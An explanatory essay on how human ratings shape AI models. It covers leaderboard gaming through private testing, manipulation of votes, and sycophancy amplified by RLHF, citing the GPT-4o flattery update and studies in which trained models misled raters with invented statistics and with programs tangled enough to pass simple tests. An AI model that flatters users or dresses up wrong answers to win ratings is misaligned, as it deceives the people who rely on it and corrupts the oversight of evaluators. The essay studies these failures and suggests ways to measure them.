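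Singh and colleagues submitted the same model to the real site twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about 20 points, which suggests a typical error of about 10. With errors of that size, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high. That lead over an equally good rival would imply winning 53% of votes instead of 50%.

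In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the two copies' margins of error overlapped, so their scores did not really differ. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who can choose between two scores for the same model will choose the higher one, and the gain comes from random error.

LMArena had a better argument about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a simulation in which private testing raised the best score by as much as 100 points, and it also reports a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions. LMArena replied that these figures depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

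The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Identical copies of a model get different scores only by chance, and the gap tends to shrink with more votes. But developers usually test versions that differ. When Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model, the versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them. Some of that gap may have been chance, but if visitors preferred one version, choosing it was a real improvement by the site's standard.

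LMArena reasonably argued that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues agreed that there are valid reasons for private tests, but objected to some developers getting many more attempts than others. A company that tests 27 versions can beat a rival that enters only one, even if the rival's models are better on average. The most popular version also may not be the most useful, since developers can tune models to please voters.

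The two sides also disagreed about whether the rules were fair. Singh and colleagues believed that only some developers knew about private testing. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard. LMArena said that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could use it, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Both accounts could be partly right, and even a rule open to everyone favours large companies, which have more versions to test.

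The effect of luck also shrinks as new people vote. Suppose luck makes a version's score 20 points too high after its first 1,000 votes. If another 2,000 visitors judge it after its release, and luck neither raises nor lowers their average, the combined score will be about 7 points too high. If the site counted only the later votes, the expected error from choosing a lucky version would disappear.

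Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), take the first approach. Developers may still test several unreleased versions, but Arena labels a released model's score "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. If the public model differs from a version that visitors could openly use before its release, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can be retested. Arena also publishes a list of retired models, which Singh and colleagues requested after finding that 205 models had quietly stopped appearing.

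Arena has not adopted their main proposal, which was to publish every score, including those of versions that developers abandon. A developer still gets the results of an anonymous test privately and can withdraw the version before the test ends, but it can't stop the test of a model that is already public.

Visitors may test unreleased models more often than they realise. The rules require at least 20% of comparisons to be between two public models, so up to 80% could include an unreleased one. The FAQ presents this as early access to new models, which some visitors surely enjoy, but it also gives developers free product testing.

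### Does removing pay remove the motive to cheat?

Unpaid raters have one less reason to take shortcuts. A visitor to Arena gains no money by voting quickly, and anyone who is bored can leave. But other rewards can encourage shortcuts if people can collect them without doing the work. Volunteers on OpenAssistant pasted in answers from ChatGPT even though they could earn only points and a place on a leaderboard.

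Anyone who profits from a model's rank has a motive to manipulate votes, whether or not the voters are paid. This includes developers, who gain publicity from a high rank, and gamblers. Raab (2025) reported that people were trading about $20 million that August on markets about AI, including bets on which company had the top model. Early that month, one trader made $10,000 in a few hours by betting against the success of GPT-5's release, after noticing that others had misread a ranking site that seemed to favour the model. That trader won fairly, but a gambler who could change the ranking could make a similar profit dishonestly.

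Removing pay therefore changes who has a motive to cheat. Ordinary raters have less to gain from rushing, but outsiders can gain a great deal from changing the public result. Their manipulation is also harder to average out than rushed ratings, since a manipulator's votes all favour the same side.

Arena's open voting and public ranking also invite manipulation, so the lack of pay isn't the only cause. A developer's paid raters usually work on a private project that strangers can't join. If Arena paid a dollar a vote, gamblers and developers would still have the same reasons to interfere, and the money would also attract people who rushed through their votes to earn it. A user who presses thumbs-up inside a chatbot is unpaid too, but that rating doesn't change a public ranking that anyone can bet on.

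The prediction about unpaid raters is therefore plausible for most people who vote, although nobody has measured how many vote out of loyalty or carelessness. But it is a poor guide to how safe the ratings are from manipulation, because Ekbia and Nardi's account covers the people who supply cheap labour and the companies that profit from it, not outsiders such as a gambler who interferes with a leaderboard.

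## Do models learn to exploit what raters enjoy?

Rater exploitation is a model's learned tendency to produce what raters favour instead of what is correct or useful. Unlike leaderboard manipulation, it can arise without anyone intending it, because training rewards whatever raters favour. Raters may favour a wrong answer because they enjoy it more, or just because they don't notice that it is wrong.

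### How enjoyment could raise a score

A volunteer who enjoys classifying galaxies doesn't get that enjoyment from one answer being right. For a chatbot user or an Arena visitor, much of the pleasure comes from the answer, which is also what they are rating. Suppose a user shows a chatbot a short story and asks if it is ready to send to a magazine. An honest reply points out two weak scenes, and a flattering one calls the story a triumph. The flattering reply could raise both the user's enjoyment and the model's score:

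1. The user enjoys the praise more than the criticism.
2. Nobody has told the user what standard to apply, so the user goes by that enjoyment and presses thumbs-up on the praise.
3. Training on many such ratings makes flattering replies more common, and the next users get more praise to rate.

Ekbia and Nardi did not describe this process. It adds to their account the idea that a reward raters feel can bias their judgment if it comes from the output they are judging.

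Contract raters earn the same whichever answer wins, and they usually have written instructions to follow. They are also usually reading a stranger's story, so praise for it probably gives them little pleasure, though they may still like a cheerful answer. Arena visitors also gain nothing by voting for the more pleasant answer, because they have already read both. The extension only requires that people take their enjoyment as a sign of quality.

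Even a slight bias could matter. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how training magnifies it. (Sycophancy is the usual term for a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.) In the simplest case, all flattering replies get one score and all honest replies get another. Let *p* be the share of replies that flatter before training, Δ the flattering replies' lead in score, and β how hard training pushes towards high scores. After training, the share is

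$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\beta\Delta}}{p\,e^{\beta\Delta} + 1 - p}$$

If raters choose the flattering reply 55 times in 100, the Bradley–Terry formula scores it about 0.2 higher than the alternative. A model that flatters in 20% of its replies before training would then flatter in 23% at β = 1, 41% at β = 5 and 65% at β = 10. A model that starts at 1% would reach only 7% even at β = 10, because this kind of training works by making existing tendencies more or less common.

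Real scores vary from reply to reply, so when training pushes hard toward high scores, a few flattering replies with very high scores can outweigh honest replies that score better on average. In computer experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often scored agreement above correction, and that this changed the models' behaviour in every configuration they considered. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to keep training from making the model more sycophantic.

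### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI has publicly linked user ratings to flattery in one of its models. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. By 27 April, it had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version the next day, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

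In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. On 2 May, it explained in more detail that it had combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One of them added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift.

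This is good evidence that user ratings can contribute to flattery, but it doesn't establish how much they contributed here. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and named thumbs ratings as one of several possible causes. Neither explanation gives the weight of the new signal or compares the model with a version trained without it. The first describes thumbs ratings as part of how OpenAI normally teaches its models, while the second presents them as an additional reward signal in this update. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, understood this to be the first time the company had added such a reward. In a comment reproduced in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, Lowe called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

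It is also unclear whether people who pressed thumbs-up on bad advice enjoyed the encouragement or believed the advice was good.

OpenAI's tests before the release could have missed the problem because, like the training, they relied on user feedback. The company tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and how much they used it. If enjoyment biases ratings, a test based on ratings will tend to approve a model that exploits the bias. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. It had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage.

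The testers were judging how the model should behave, while users were presumably having their own conversations, so the difference fits the extension. But the testers also had far more experience judging models, which could explain the difference just as well. Users also don't always enjoy flattery. Their feedback after the full release was one of the signs that led OpenAI to withdraw the update within days.

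### Do people choose flattering answers?

The early evidence on flattery in ratings comes mostly from paid workers. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) used 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic collected from crowdworkers who chatted with its models. Sharma, Tong and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, funnier or closer to the user's stated views. They used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the workers' choices when the others were equal.

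No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features, although the workers also favoured truthful answers. Together, the features predicted 71.3% of choices in a held-out set, about as many as a large preference model trained on the same data did.

These small preferences only sometimes made the trained model more sycophantic. When Sharma and colleagues used the preference model for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two kinds of sycophancy became less common. During reinforcement learning, two kinds became more common, including praising an argument because the user liked it. Some sycophancy was present before that stage, so human choices can't be the only cause.

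In a newer study, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) compared paid and unpaid raters using HH-RLHF, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset built to study diverse values with annotators in five countries. They argue that agreeing with a user is a fault only if the user's claim is wrong or needs qualification, so they had an AI grader classify both the user's claims and how far each answer agreed with them. In a check on 299 answers, the grader matched the majority of three researchers 92% of the time.

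The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| | HH-RLHF (paid crowdworkers) | Chatbot Arena (unpaid visitors) | Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| User makes a valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
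| User makes an invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Low stakes | +12.5 | +7.8 | +1.0 |
| High stakes | +2.9 | +16.3 | +1.8 |

Over all comparisons, the bias isn't stronger among the unpaid visitors, although it should be if enjoyment causes it. Excluding the many comparisons where the two answers were equally agreeable, the paid crowdworkers and the unpaid visitors each chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time, compared with 52% for Community Alignment. Much of this preference is harmless, since people often favoured agreement with true claims.

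The results for invalid moral and interpersonal claims fit the extension much better. One such claim might be that a friend who cancelled dinner once must be selfish. Visitors strongly favoured answers that agreed with such claims, while crowdworkers favoured them only slightly. Visitors' preference for agreement also rose with the stakes, while crowdworkers' fell. A visitor describing a real quarrel has more reason to want support than a worker paid to make conversation.

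But the people in these datasets judged different answers to different questions. In Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable answer may also have come from a better model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the instructions matter too. An Arena visitor may pick a personal favourite, while a Community Alignment annotator may think more about values. Without a measure of enjoyment, the pattern is promising but inconclusive.

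Sycophancy persists in current models, though it varies a lot by subject. Anthropic's 2026 study *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, quoted by Willison, used an automatic classifier and found sycophancy in 9% of personal guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. People may especially want approval on these two subjects, and it is also hard to check whether an answer about them is right.

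Besides ratings, information in the prompt can contribute to the problem. In tests of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that adding a matching profile of the user just before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points, with no change to the models' training.

### Confident answers and long ones

A confident answer can mislead people without flattering them. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had several language models answer how-to questions, summarise news articles and write product descriptions. They told the models to write some answers cautiously and others with authority. Crowdworkers marked errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a smaller sample themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

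| Tone of the answer | Factual errors according to crowdworkers | Factual errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers had the most errors, but the crowdworkers reported the fewest in them. The researchers admit that their own ratings were not strictly unbiased, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 22 points. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong. This helps explain why their true error rate was lower, but not why crowdworkers missed so many errors in the assertive answers.

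Hosking and colleagues told the crowdworkers to check facts with Wikipedia or Google, and paid them 60p for each pair of answers. Median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical worker had less than three minutes to read both answers and look for several kinds of error. Other people rated the assertive answers slightly higher for overall quality, but the researchers did not ask whether anyone enjoyed them.

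Length can also win votes. In 2024, Chatbot Arena's operators introduced a ranking that adjusts for the length of answers and for formatting such as headings, lists and bold text, and they later made it the default. The adjustment adds a term for style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B+c\,d)}}$$

Here *d* is the difference in style between the two answers, and *c* is how much that difference affects votes. The site estimates *c* and the models' scores together from the votes. This is possible because the same model's answers are longer than its opponent's in some comparisons and shorter in others.

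Suppose two models are equally good, but one always writes longer answers and wins 56 of every 100 votes because of it. The ordinary formula would give the wordier model a lead of about 42 points on Arena's scale. The adjusted formula would ideally attribute those wins to length and give both models the same score.

Longer answers are sometimes better because they contain something useful, and the adjustment may then lower a model's score unfairly. It also covers only what software can count, and flattery is much harder to count than headings. The adjustment doesn't change the votes themselves, so a developer who trains a model on them will still reward it for length.

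Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 showed how much a version tuned for voters can differ from the public one. Meta advertised a Chatbot Arena score that put its Maverick model second, but the score belonged to an experimental chat version that was not available to download. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons, in which it often wrote long, chatty answers with many emojis. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human preferences. When LMArena tested the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd.

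The fall from second to 32nd doesn't isolate the effect of chattiness, because the two versions may have differed in other ways. Luck may also have helped the higher-ranked version, since Meta had privately tested many versions. Still, visitors strongly preferred one version to the other, and some of the difference was easy to see. They may have found the chatty answers more fun, or taken their length and enthusiasm as signs of knowledge.

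### Too little time to know better

The main rival explanation is that raters choose bad answers because they lack the time or knowledge to recognise them. If so, paid raters who try hard should make the same mistakes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested raters who had good reason to be careful.

Wen and colleagues used two tasks to compare raters' judgments of models before and after RLHF. In one, 35 people hired through Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors, read a model's answer to a question about a long passage. The answer came with an argument, and the raters had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and they also earned more for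 being right. The table gives the share of wrong answers that the raters accepted as right.

| Task and source of the training reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, with a reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

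The models barely improved at the tasks but became better at making wrong answers look right, for instance by inventing statistics, quoting the passage selectively or writing tangled programs that passed the raters' simple tests. The raters kept trying. Those on the reading task used their full three minutes with both the original and the trained model, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds, compared with 540).

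Three minutes was too short to read the average passage, which was about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or roughly 3,750 words. At 240 words a minute, reading it would take over 15 minutes.

The claim that ordinary RLHF taught the models to mislead people is much less secure. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that training on the reading task used shortened passages, so in about 86% to 88% of cases the model did not get enough of the passage to work out the answer. The reward model did not get the passage at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding right without being able to check it.

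Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used Chatbot Arena votes, but with a newer model, full passages and a few other changes. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as its reward increased. When they cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not rerun the other two setups or the tests on human raters. They still accept that training on human feedback can give a model an incentive to mislead, and they say this has happened in products that trained on user feedback. They are more doubtful about ordinary training on feedback from paid annotators.

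Their criticism concerns how the models learned to persuade and largely doesn't address the raters' mistakes. The raters had the passage in front of them and earned more for being right, but they still accepted most of the false answers that the trained models gave on the reading task. Enjoyment seems an unlikely explanation for this.

Raters may also prefer answers that flatter someone else. In another part of their study, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and attributed them to an imaginary user. For each one, a model wrote a persuasive answer that agreed with it and a helpful answer that corrected it. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without access to the internet. They generally preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise.

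AI judges can favour agreement too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an AI judge whose grading criteria emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. They chose these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained with criteria that played those values down. No person rated these answers, so a rater's enjoyment can't explain the difference.

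Raters' lack of time and knowledge is therefore the better-supported explanation for factual errors. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) similarly argues that raters can't tell an answer with invented references from a well-sourced one unless they check, and that checking is expensive and developers tend to leave it out when they collect preferences. Enjoyment is a more plausible explanation for personal advice and praise, where a user may know that an answer is too kind and like it anyway. Both explanations can also apply at once, since someone who can't check an answer may have little to judge it by except how it feels to read.

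### An experiment to separate the two

To separate the explanations, researchers could have the person being flattered and a stranger judge the same feedback. They would ask a few hundred people to summarise a short news article, then keep the summaries that contain a factual mistake. For each summary, they would prepare one piece of feedback that praises it warmly and misses the mistake, and another that politely corrects the mistake. The summary's writer and a stranger who had read the same article would each choose the more helpful feedback, for the same hourly pay.

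Half of each group would have one minute and no help. The other half would have as long as they liked, with the sentence that exposed the mistake highlighted in the article. The results might look like these invented figures for how often people chose the flattering feedback:

| | One minute, no help | Unlimited time, sentence highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Writer of the summary | 45% | 25% |
| Stranger | 30% | 10% |

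The drop of 20 points from left to right would be the effect of time and information. The writers' 15-point lead over the strangers is harder to interpret in the left-hand column, because a writer who made a mistake may have misunderstood the article. A gap in the right-hand column would suggest that people favour praise for their own work even when they can see the right answer. If the gap disappeared there, the enjoyment explanation would be doubtful.

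Pride could produce the same gap, because a writer may reject a correction to avoid admitting a mistake. After the writers chose, the researchers could ask them how much they had enjoyed each piece of feedback. If writers who enjoyed the praise most were also the most likely to choose it, enjoyment would be the more likely cause, though pride and enjoyment may be hard to separate completely. The researchers could also test the contrast between volunteers and contract raters by offering a surprise fee to a random half of a group of volunteers.

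If raters mainly lack time and information, a developer can give them more of both. If they are choosing what they enjoy, extra time may not help much, and it would make more sense to have someone other than the user judge the AI's answer.
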